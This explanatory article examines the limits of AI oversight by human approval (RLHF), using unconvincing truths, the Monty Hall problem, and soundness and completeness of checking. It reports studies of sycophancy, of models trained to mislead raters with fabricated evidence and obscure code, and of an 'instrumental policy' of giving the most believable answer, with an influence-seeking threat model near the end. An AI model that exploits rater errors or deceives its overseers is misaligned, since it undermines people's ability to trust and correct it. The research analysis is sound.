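# Truths that humans cannot be convinced of, and how they limit the oversight of AI by approval

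## Training by approval, and why a true answer may fail to convince

Approval-based oversight steers an AI system by rewarding the outputs that a human rater, or a model standing in for one, approves of. Developers of chatbots and other language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) use it to make their systems helpful and honest. Because rewards depend on approval, a correct answer earns one only if the rater can be convinced of it. A rater may lack the time or background to follow the reasons, or may hold a belief that rules the answer out in advance. AI safety researchers disagree about how common it is for correct answers to fail in this way, and to what extent better ways of arguing and checking could convince raters.

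### How approval becomes a reward

The standard method of training by approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a higher numerical reward. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so RLHF bases the reward on human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers that people wrote. Raters then say which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

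Using a second model to score answers saves money because people don't have to read them all, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The textbook also explains that people compare pairs of answers because the scores they give are inconsistent. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the method to production scale, according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

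The reward model gives each answer a score r, and in the usual statistical model the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 88 percent when A's score is two points higher. The reward model is trained to give the scores that best fit the choices raters made. In the last stage, the language model is trained to maximise the score of its answers minus a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

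Variants of this method still train models by approval. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of written principles, so a machine's approval replaces much of the human labelling. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both human and AI feedback as common in current training, but calls human labels expensive and machine labels brittle. Developers have an alternative to approval when a program can run a test or a proof checker can go through every step, so the difficulty lies with questions that have no such check.

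### Why the reward stops at what raters accept

In this procedure, the truth of an answer affects the reward only by affecting what raters choose. Suppose that a question has one correct answer and one familiar wrong one, and that 70 percent of raters prefer the wrong one even after reading the best case for each. To fit their choices, the reward model scores the wrong answer about 0.85 points higher. Suppose also that the language model gave the correct answer nine times out of ten before this training. Under a drift penalty of weight β, the policy with the highest total reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the correct answer by (3/7)^10, or about 0.0002, so the trained model gives that answer roughly once in five hundred attempts.

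These figures are illustrative, and real training seldom reaches its mathematical optimum, but it still pushes a model toward the wrong answer whenever most raters prefer that answer. Hiring more raters of the same sort would only make the estimate of 70 percent more exact. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that random errors should average out over training, leaving systematic error as the concern. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, observed that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best.

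Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) warned in *AI safety via debate* that human judging during training can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly, and proposed having two AI systems argue in front of the person instead. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) argued that a reward based on human evaluations would not work well for an AI that knew more physics than any human, even if it worked for the models of the day. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute gives a more everyday example, in which a model writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

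Scalable oversight is the general problem of rewarding an AI system correctly for behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. This includes behaviour they could judge given enough time, such as code that would take a month to study, because a month is too long to wait for a reward during training. Most proposed methods try to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people get right. These methods have to guard against raters rejecting true answers as well as accepting false ones, but most writing on the subject has focused on the acceptance of false answers.

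### Unconvincing truths

An unconvincing truth is a correct answer that a given rater will not accept with the time and help available, however well anyone argues for it. A correct answer that the rater rejects only because it was argued badly does not count. This makes unconvincing truths hard to identify with certainty, because an argument nobody has tried might still convince the rater.

The claim that some truths cannot convince people has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that a particular rater will not accept a true answer. A developer can often deal with that by finding another rater, such as a physicist for physics questions. A stronger version is that no rater will accept the answer within the budget, meaning the reading time, tools and advice that the developer can provide for each judgement. The strongest is that no human could ever be convinced, even with unlimited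 time and the best possible help.

Approval training has a problem even if humans could eventually be convinced of every truth. Developers fit the reward model to the judgements people made within the budget, not to what those people would have concluded after a year of study. The stronger claim, that some truths could never convince any human, is also much harder to defend. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, a blog post, at first suggested that some ideas, perhaps including string theory, might be beyond human verifiers however they were broken down. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a verifier above some threshold of general ability should in principle be able to follow any concept through debate. The post's author came to agree, and kept only the practical worry about ideas that would take many generations to explain.

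### What stands in the way

The most obvious reason a true answer may fail to convince is that its justification is too long for a person to check. Irving and Askell give the example of designing the best transit system, which may require more computation than a person can carry out. A plan is the best only if it is better than an enormous number of others, and a rater with an hour can look at only a handful of them.

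An expert's reason may also be tacit. A researcher can be right that a project will fail but be able to cite only a feel for such things, acquired from many earlier projects. Buhl and colleagues suggest that some truths in AI research might be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and that research taste may be hard to defend by deduction. They add that turning such knowledge into explicit arguments might take very large argument trees, so the reason would no longer be tacit but would be very long.

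Sometimes a rater lacks the concepts needed to understand a true answer. *The limits of AI safety via debate* describes a traveller from the present trying to persuade someone in the year 1800 that the traveller has played the video game Fortnite, while an equally well-informed opponent denies it. The listener has no notion of a computer. Shah replied that the listener does not need to understand electricity, only to find the claim more plausible than the counterclaim. This is a much easier standard to meet, and it fits RLHF, where an answer has to be preferred to its rival but need not be fully believed. However, something in the story must still make it seem more plausible than its denial to a person from 1800.

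A firm prior belief can lead a rater to reject a true answer that they understand. Someone convinced that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to reject a true statement about how the United States restricted the market for them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims of this kind. A single adviser, assigned the true side in some sessions and the false side in others, left people's accuracy about the same (51 percent before, 49 percent after).

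The fifth cause is that the rater lacks access to the fact, however simple the fact is. Suppose two advisers, one truthful and one lying, see a coin toss that the rater does not. The liar can say anything the truthful adviser can, with equal confidence, so no argument gives the rater grounds to do better than chance. Being cleverer or having a century to think would not help. Irving and Askell use this case to show that a debate needs some facts the judge can check. The strongest claim, that no human could ever be convinced, therefore holds most clearly for a fact that any child would grasp on seeing the coin.

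Finally, people may not share a standard of correctness. In the trust game, an economics experiment, an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. Irving and Askell point out that returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. They also expect some disagreements about good and bad actions to persist even after unlimited reflection. It is doubtful that an answer to such a disputed question counts as an unconvincing truth, because a rater who rejects it may not be overlooking anything. AISI sets these cases aside by assuming that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know, and the term "unconvincing truth" makes most sense under that assumption.

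### The Monty Hall problem

Even a short proof of an elementary result can fail to convince a mathematically trained audience. The best-known evidence is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant on a game show faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat, and offers a switch to door 2. Should the contestant switch?

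The answer depends on rules that the usual telling leaves out. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* spells them out: the car is equally likely to be behind each door, the host must always open an unchosen door with a goat behind it, and the host picks at random when two such doors are available. Under these rules, if the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, the host never does. The probability that the car is behind door 2, given that door 3 has opened, is therefore

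(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

Switching wins two times in three. The first pick, door 1, is right a third of the time. The host can always reveal a goat whether or not that pick is right, so the reveal leaves the chance that the prize is behind door 1 at 1/3. The chance that it is behind door 2 is therefore 2/3.

*Monty Hall and the 'Leibniz Illusion'*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, traces the dispute to 1975, when the biostatistician Steve Selvin published the problem with its solution. Several colleagues disputed the solution, and Selvin had to follow up with a formal proof. A larger dispute began in September 1990, after the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer in *Parade*, a magazine with millions of readers. Tierney (1991), in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, reported vos Savant's estimate that she had received 10,000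 letters, the great majority disagreeing with her. Close to 1,000 came from people with doctorates, and many were on the letterheads of mathematics and science departments. Robert Sachs, a professor of mathematics at George Mason University, wrote "You blew it!" and argued that once one door is shown to be a loser, each of the other two has a 1/2 probability of winning.

The letters show that expertise gave little protection against the error. They don't show what share of all readers got the problem wrong, because people who agreed had less reason to write. If a developer had trained a reward model on these correspondents' choices between "switch" and "it makes no difference", the model would have scored the wrong answer higher, even if the developer had asked only the mathematicians among them.

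Some of the critics could have defended their answer by pointing out that the problem, as vos Savant first printed it, did not require the host to offer a switch, but hardly any did. Monty Hall, the real host of the show, noticed this while playing the game with Tierney, and then won eight rounds in a row by offering the switch only when the first pick was right. Martin Gardner, who had published a version of the puzzle in 1959, told Tierney that against a malevolent host the chance of winning by switching could be as low as zero. But vos Savant replied that the critics had not raised this objection and had never got past their first mistaken impression. The psychologist Ruma Falk, whose work Chance discusses, called this impression, that two remaining possibilities must be equally likely, the uniformity belief. Falk found that people with and without statistical training held it with great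 confidence.

Argument did little to convince readers. When vos Savant set out a table of the six possible outcomes in a second column, the replies grew more sarcastic. In a third, vos Savant asked school classes to play the game with three paper cups and a penny, 200 times with each strategy. As many as 50,000 students did so, and almost all the experiments showed that switching doubles the chance of winning. Chance treats this as the turning point. Many people then wrote in to say they had changed their minds, though a substantial minority held out. Sachs conceded, and told Tierney of an "intense professional embarrassment".

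Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, went through the same sequence in private. In *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes’ Theorem*, Vazsonyi recalls telling Erdős the answer and hearing that it was impossible. Vazsonyi then showed him a decision tree, the diagram he used to teach the problem to undergraduates, but it did not convince him. An hour later Erdős came back irritated, demanding to know why one should switch. A computer simulation finally convinced him that one should, but he understood the reason only some days later, when the mathematician Ron Graham explained it to him. Vazsonyi could not follow Graham's explanation. He had seen verbal arguments convince many individuals, some of them of the wrong answer, but had never seen any single explanation convince many people.

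By the definition above, the answer to the Monty Hall problem was an unconvincing truth for many capable people when the argument had to fit in a magazine column. It stopped being one when they could watch the game played over and over. Erdős accepted the answer before he understood it, and his acceptance would have been enough for training a reward model. Repetition was possible because anyone with three cups and a penny can play the game hundreds of times in an afternoon. Few hard questions can be tested this way. A rater who doubts a transit plan or an expert's hunch about a research project can't run such an experiment.

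## Rejecting the truth and accepting falsehood as two different errors

A rater can make two errors, rejecting a correct answer or approving an incorrect one. Marilyn vos Savant's critics made both at once, because the Monty Hall problem has only two serious answers and rejecting one meant accepting the other. More often, a rater makes one error without the other. A rater could avoid the first error entirely by approving everything, or the second by approving nothing. Theoretical computer scientists call avoiding the first error completeness and avoiding the second soundness, and these terms let us state exactly when approval training rewards the truth.

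### Completeness and soundness

The names come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has a great deal of it but whom the verifier does not trust. Suppose a prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

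A checking procedure is complete if it accepts correct answers when someone argues for them as well as possible, and sound if it rejects wrong answers even when someone argues for them as well as possible. The ball test is perfectly complete and almost perfectly sound. Textbook definitions require only that the verifier accept a true statement with probability at least 2/3 if the prover is honest, and a false one with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. These bounds are enough because the verifier can repeat the test with fresh coin tosses until the chance of error is as small as anyone likes.

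Let c be the chance that a rater approves the correct answer when it is presented as persuasively as possible, and s the chance that the rater approves the most persuasive wrong answer. The theory's guarantee covers every statement, but a rater may have a high c and a low s on most questions and a low c and a high s on others. On those other questions, asking more raters and following the majority makes both errors more likely. Suppose that 20 percent of raters would approve the correct answer to a question and 60 percent would approve the most persuasive wrong one. A developer who goes with the majority of eleven raters will approve the correct answer about 1 percent of the time and the wrong one about 75 percent of the time.

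### When approval training rewards the truth

Suppose that approval pays 1 and rejection pays 0, and that the system knows the correct answer and can argue for any answer as well as anyone could. If it gives the correct answer with probability p, and the most persuasive wrong answer otherwise, its expected reward is

pc + (1 − p)s = s + p(c − s).

The best policy depends only on which of c and s is larger. When c exceeds s, the reward grows with p, so the best policy is always to give the correct answer; if s exceeds c, it is never to give it. A truth that convinces 20 percent of raters earns more reward than the most convincing falsehood if that falsehood convinces 10 percent, but a truth that convinces 90 percent earns less if the falsehood convinces 95 percent. The drift penalty weakens this result where c and s are close but does not reverse it.

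Suppose that c is 0.9 and s is 0.3 on 70 of 100 questions, and that c is 0.2 and s is 0.6 on the other 30. A system trained until it maximizes approval is right on the 70 and wrong on the 30. It wins approval on 81 questions on average (70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6), while a system that always told the truth would win it on 69 (70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2). A developer who tracked only approval would see a gain of 12 points from a change that made 30 answers wrong. Average rates would not reveal the problem either, because c averages 0.69 over all 100 questions and s averages only 0.39.

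As systems improve, s may grow, because it depends on the most persuasive wrong answer a system can find, and a more capable system can search through more of them. A question usually has many wrong answers but only one correct answer, or a few equivalent ones. A more capable system can also explain the truth better, which raises c, but only as far as the real reasons allow, and those may be long or unfamiliar, whereas it can support a wrong answer with whatever reasons sound best.

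### Stricter raters and a reward for "I don't know"

A developer who learns that raters have been approving falsehoods will probably ask them to be more careful. Suppose stricter raters have a c of 0.8 and an s of 0.1 on the easy questions, and a c of 0.05 and an s of 0.1 on the hard ones. They now reject one truth in five on the easy questions, up from one in ten, and they still approve falsehoods more often than truths on the hard ones. The developer therefore also gives the system a reward of 0.3 whenever it answers "I don't know".

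| Questions | Raters | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | "I don't know" | Best-paid response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 easy | Lenient | 0.9 | 0.3 | not offered | Correct answer |
| 30 hard | Lenient | 0.2 | 0.6 | not offered | Wrong answer |
| 70 easy | Strict | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Correct answer |
| 30 hard | Strict | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | "I don't know" |

The 30 wrong answers become silence, which is an improvement. A reward of 0.3 for silence works only with the stricter raters. With the lenient ones, it would change nothing, because a wrong answer to a hard question still earns 0.6. The reward would have to be between 0.6 and 0.9, high enough that the system stays silent instead of giving false answers, and low enough that it still answers the easy questions. Stricter raters widen that range to between 0.1 and 0.8, which helps a developer who does not know the exact rates.

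But the system still never states the 30 truths. It returns to falsehoods if the reward for silence is lowered, and it stops answering even the easy questions if the reward is raised far enough. Some proposals for debate include a similar reward for debaters who admit ignorance. Like this one, it can make silence more rewarding than a falsehood, but it cannot raise c.

### What each error costs

An accepted falsehood often comes to light when people act on it and the program crashes or the patient fails to recover. The developer can then find the answer that caused the trouble and warn the raters about others like it. Nobody acts on a rejected truth, and after training the system no longer offers it, so it does not appear in later records either. In the strict version of the example, the developer sees "I don't know" on 30 questions and cannot tell whether the system knows the answers, because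 a system that knew none of them would respond in the same way.

The two errors also have different consequences. Accepting a falsehood can mean releasing insecure code or wrongly believing that a system is safe. Rejecting a truth usually means missing a benefit, such as a better drug or a cheaper transit plan. This helps explain why AI safety work has concentrated on soundness. A sound but incomplete procedure is safe but less useful than it could be, and a cautious developer may well accept that tradeoff.

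The division is rough, though, because the rejected truth may itself be a warning. Rejecting the truth also leads to falsehood unless silence is rewarded, because the system moves to the remaining answer with the highest reward. On the 30 hard questions, lenient raters approve the best wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If c on those questions were 0.7 instead of 0.2, the system would never give the wrong answer, although raters would be just as willing to accept it.

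### How often people follow a single adviser

People who use a chatbot normally hear from one adviser, with nobody arguing the other side. Debate researchers call this consultancy and compare debate with it. Raters are in a similar position, since they read a model's answers without a critic.

Researchers in human-computer interaction study the two errors under other names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, because many would have given the same answer unaided. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an alternative, the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's.

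In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-option questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with an adviser, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade them. For each question, the experimenters secretly assigned the adviser the right or the wrong answer to argue for. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those with the AI adviser were 12 points more accurate when it argued for the right answer and 15 points less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

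Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked harder questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, which people answered correctly about half the time. Participants first answered 30 of these alone and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. Most of the four experiments used only AI advisers, but the last also used human advisers. The table compares the final conversations from that last experiment, in which the adviser always opposed the participant's first answer, with the results of Liu and colleagues.

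| Study and adviser | Followed the adviser to the correct answer | Followed the adviser to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, AI | 89% | 46% |
| Liu and colleagues, human | 85% | 35% |
| Jones and colleagues, AI | 78% | 63% |
| Jones and colleagues, human | 65% | 33% |

People therefore rejected correct AI advice 11 percent of the time in one study and 22 percent in the other. The first figure overstates how persuasive the truth was, because people got 70 percent of the answers right when they took the quiz alone. The second counts only people who started out wrong, so it is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often the truth fails to convince people.

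In both studies, replacing a human adviser with an AI raised acceptance of falsehood more than acceptance of the truth. The increases were 10 and 3 points in the quiz, and 30 and 13 points in the later experiment. We would expect this if s grows with the arguer's skill, but the evidence that it does is suggestive at best. In the quiz, acceptance of the truth was already near its ceiling, and in the later experiment the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

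The fullest comparison pools 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant, drawn from all four experiments by Jones and colleagues. The AI persuaded the participant 81 percent of the time when it was right and 71 percent when it was wrong. Almost all of this gap came from people who had been confident at the start. In the fitted model, the AI's success rate with people who were only 50 percent confident was 83 percent for true answers and 82 percent for false ones. With people who were 90 percent confident, it was 77 percent if they had been wrong and 60 percent if they had been right. So people who knew the answer well had some protection against a persuasive falsehood, while people who knew little had almost none.

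Nearly a quarter of the confidently wrong people also kept their wrong answer after hearing the case for the right one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a related finding that some users hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when those predictions are far more accurate than people's. These rejections show that people don't accept some truths when time and argument are limited. Conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average, and the same people might have accepted the truth after an hour or if they had heard the best argument for it.

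Some of the truth's advantage also came from AI advisers conceding when they had to defend a falsehood. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and AI advisers that had to argue for day 5 conceded in more than half of their conversations. Across the four experiments, the AI conceded in 8 percent of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 where it defended the truth. When Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations with concessions, the overall advantage of the truth fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5, the newer of the two models they used, never conceded in 702 conversations.

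The advisers' persuasiveness had little to do with being right. Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser that flattered the participant in its opening message was more likely to succeed, after controlling for how the participant had begun. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders to words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". A system can use flattery and certainty to support any answer, so they raise both c and s.

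The average lead of ten points does not mean the truth would win on every question. In the worked example the average lead was 30 points, and falsehood still won on 30 of 100 questions. To predict what approval training would do, a developer would need c and s for each question, or at least for each kind of question.

### Changing what people accept

Greater caution can lower c along with s, but some changes may reduce one error without increasing the other. Explanations do not seem to be among them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews findings that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect. It also reports that giving sources can help people reject a language model's wrong answers. A source gives the reader something to check, which an explanation by itself may not.

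Restricting the adviser to accurate arguments had a larger effect in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. The theories were overwhelmingly false. A model without its usual safeguards, permitted to lie, raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that was not significant. The experimenters then told a standard model to use only accurate arguments. The increase in belief when it argued for a theory fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it argued against one stayed roughly the same, at 11.0.

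This lowers s and barely changes c, which is what a developer would want. It worked because the model could distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones and followed the instruction. Training by approval does not reward a model for doing either unless raters can spot the inaccurate claims.

A developer can also pay raters to be careful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond to such incentives. Their 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The experimenters chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36 percent of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6 percent of the time. In a later experiment, the experimenters paid ten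 cents for each right answer, deducted ten for each wrong one and reminded participants of this before every question. These incentives raised the rate at which participants with AI declined from 2 to 8 percent and their share of correct answers from 11 to 16 percent, compared with about 27 percent correct without AI.

Incentives therefore helped, but people shown a fluent answer were still far more willing to commit to an answer than people who weren't. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments measure only how often people accept falsehoods, not how many correct answers the same incentives would lead them to reject.

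### Whether accepted falsehoods come to light

The belief that Costello and colleagues induced in their first experiment was easy to undo. They told participants about the deception, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. But the experimenters knew the first AI had misled people and told them immediately.

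People may learn very little about an adviser if they never find out the right answers. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed four questions with an AI without being told the correct answers. On a fifth question, which they were unsure about, the AI persuaded 89 percent of them if it had argued for the wrong answer all four times, and 90 percent if it had argued for the right answer all four times. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61 and 95 percent. A developer can give raters such feedback on questions with known answers, but not on questions for which human approval is the only available test.

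People learned more in the study by Liu and colleagues. Over its ten questions, they followed the AI's wrong advice less and less, while their willingness to follow its right advice did not fall significantly. But catching a falsehood may also make raters stricter toward the next answer, even a true one. After people had stayed confident in the right answer against Claude's arguments for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed its advice, right or wrong, dropped from 73 to 61 percent.

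### What approval training did to the models

In the experiments so far, people told the AI which side to argue. If the condition on c and s is right, training by approval should lead a model to pick the persuasive side without being told to. The early evidence concerned sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of task. In existing data on human preferences, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. For those comparisons s was above c, and training against the reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

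Later work clarified the role of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every model with further training did. When the user named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included imitating example answers as well as optimising for preferences, so the result does not show that approval alone is responsible. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that research on sycophancy does not examine how people perceive the answers. Without that evidence, the research cannot supply values of c and s.

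In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models by RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. People judged the answers from before and after training, with three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people approved rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the story task, from 47 to 70 percent in another, and from 30 to 48 percent in programming. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

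Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. In the story task, the reward model did not receive the story, so it could not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in about 87 percent of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly. They repeated one version of the task with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50 percent in the original. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human judgements. They do not dispute that training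 on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, though people did approve more of the wrong answers after this training. Both results fit the condition on c and s. Without the story, a reward model can score an argument only on how it sounds, so it gives the correct answer no advantage. With the story, it can favour the correct answer on many questions, and training then improves accuracy.

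In another version of the experiment, which bears on the rejection of truth, Wen and colleagues replaced the imitation of human approval with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the story questions, the model had learned to choose the right option without learning to argue for it, and its explanations often left people unsure. The correct answers that failed to convince people do not meet the definition of unconvincing truths, because nobody had argued for them well. A model rewarded for both correctness and clear explanation might have convinced many of the raters.

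## The view that approval cannot teach what raters cannot recognise

Wen and colleagues could reward only correct answers because they already knew which answers were correct. On a question that nobody can yet answer, a developer has to rely on the raters' approval. Some researchers conclude that a system trained this way will tell people only what they can recognise as true, even if it has learned much more. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argued that such a limit exists in a 2020 essay on what he called "inaccessible information". Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a bleaker conclusion from the kinds of mistake that raters make.

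### A model that predicts the planets but cannot explain them

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a model that predicts them accurately many days ahead. Flint presumes that the model has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, since they are the most compact way to predict the positions. But nobody can read the laws off the millions or billions of numbers that make up the trained model.

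The developers could also train the model to describe in words what makes the planets move. To reward true descriptions, they would have to compare the descriptions with the laws, which they don't know. They could instead reward accurate predictions together with short, plausible descriptions, but this would train the model to sound plausible. Even excellent raters could steer it away from true descriptions. When Newton published the law of gravity, Huygens and Leibniz, two of the ablest scientists of the time, objected to a force that acts across empty space.

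Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, using other things they can already check, or if a model trained on checkable things also reports it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly. Information that people cannot reach by repeating these two steps is inaccessible. Checking is a matter of degree, so Christiano simplifies by asking whether anyone could test the fact even once during training.

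By this definition, people have access to what Alice will say next but perhaps not to what she is thinking. They can see what is on a computer's screen but may be unable to tell whether someone has hacked the computer. One of Christiano's pairs describes approval-based oversight itself, since people have access to whether an argument is convincing but perhaps not to whether it is correct. A model can still learn the inaccessible half of each pair because it helps to predict the other half, as Alice's thoughts explain what she says.

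The planets are an easy case partly because Newton's law is short, and people who could never have found it could test it once they heard it. It implies that a planet's year grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 1.524^(3/2), or about 1.88, Earth years, which matches observation. Christiano was not much worried about scientific hypotheses, because they are usually simple. He worried more about tacit knowledge, such as a sense that some code will be hard to maintain.

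### The policy of giving the most believable answer

Suppose a developer takes a model that predicts Alice's behaviour and trains it to say whether Alice is happy. The model might learn to describe its picture of Alice's mind. Or it might learn what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which is to give whichever answer the person asking will find most believable. This policy can use the same knowledge of people that the model already uses for its predictions.

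Raters approve the instrumental policy's answers at least as often as the honest policy's. On each question, the honest policy's approval rate is c, the rate for the truth. The instrumental policy's approval rate is the larger of c and s, where s is the rate for the most persuasive falsehood.

Better raters would narrow the gap between the two policies without making the model honest. If c were larger than s on every training question, both policies would always give the correct answer and earn the same reward, so training would not favour either. Their answers would differ only later, on some question where a falsehood was more convincing than the truth, and the developer would have no warning from their earlier behaviour.

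Which policy a model learns would then depend on which is easier to learn. Christiano expected the instrumental policy to be easier, because it needs only a small addition to a model that already predicts people well, whereas the honest policy needs new machinery to translate the model's internal picture into words. But the instrumental policy takes more computation than simply reporting the truth, because it has to work out what is true and then what to say. Christiano thought this might help but saw no clear way to use it, because training that favoured less computation over simpler models would probably produce less capable systems.

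A weak model cannot carry out the instrumental policy well, because it doesn't understand its raters. Christiano thought that by the time models reached human level, the policy would do at least as well as honesty. If so, a developer can infer little about a stronger model from the honest answers of a weak one trained in the same way. Checking answers for consistency makes the policy harder to carry out, but a capable model can learn to anticipate any check the developer uses in training.

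*Introduction to inaccessible information* argues that training may fail to separate true explanations from merely convincing ones when people can neither check an explanation directly nor build another model that they trust to check it for them. Most of the disagreement is about whether people can build such a model. Those who favour AI assistance think that people can build trustworthy checkers step by step, while Christiano expected that such methods would eventually fail to bring out some knowledge. He did not think that debate or his own proposal, a form of recursive evaluation, was likely to be enough alone.

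### How a limit on reports could become a danger

So far the argument shows only that people would miss out on some knowledge. Christiano thought this would become dangerous if people also cared about inaccessible facts, systems that could act on such facts had an advantage over those that couldn't, and some systems used those facts to gain influence for their own purposes.

The first is hard to dispute. People want to have money in the bank, not just a statement that shows it. To support the second, Christiano imagined a company that made every decision by running experiments on easily measured quantities. It would use up everything it did not measure, including customer goodwill and code quality, and lose to competitors that took these into account. An AI system limited to plans whose merits people could verify would be at a similar disadvantage.

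The third depends on an asymmetry. To get an AI system to plan for human flourishing, developers need access to one particular quantity, which is how well things are really going for people. But a system can become dangerous by pursuing almost any long-term goal that rewards accumulating influence. For example, training on the total reward over the next 50 minutes might produce a system that pursues its total reward over the next 50 years. Such a system could use everything it knew in its plans, while people could use only what they had managed to extract from it.

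This last step is the weakest, since it requires that someone build such a system, on purpose or by accident, and that others fail to stop it. Christiano called the whole argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that one of its gaps would lead to a solution. The limit on what approval can teach does not depend on this last step. A model could withhold the best treatment for a disease because doctors would reject it, and this would be a loss even if no AI system ever sought influence.

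### Rater errors that a strong learner copies

Yudkowsky's argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) starts from the claim that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of how people will rate an answer includes these errors, so a system that learns to predict ratings well will give high scores to answers that exploit them.

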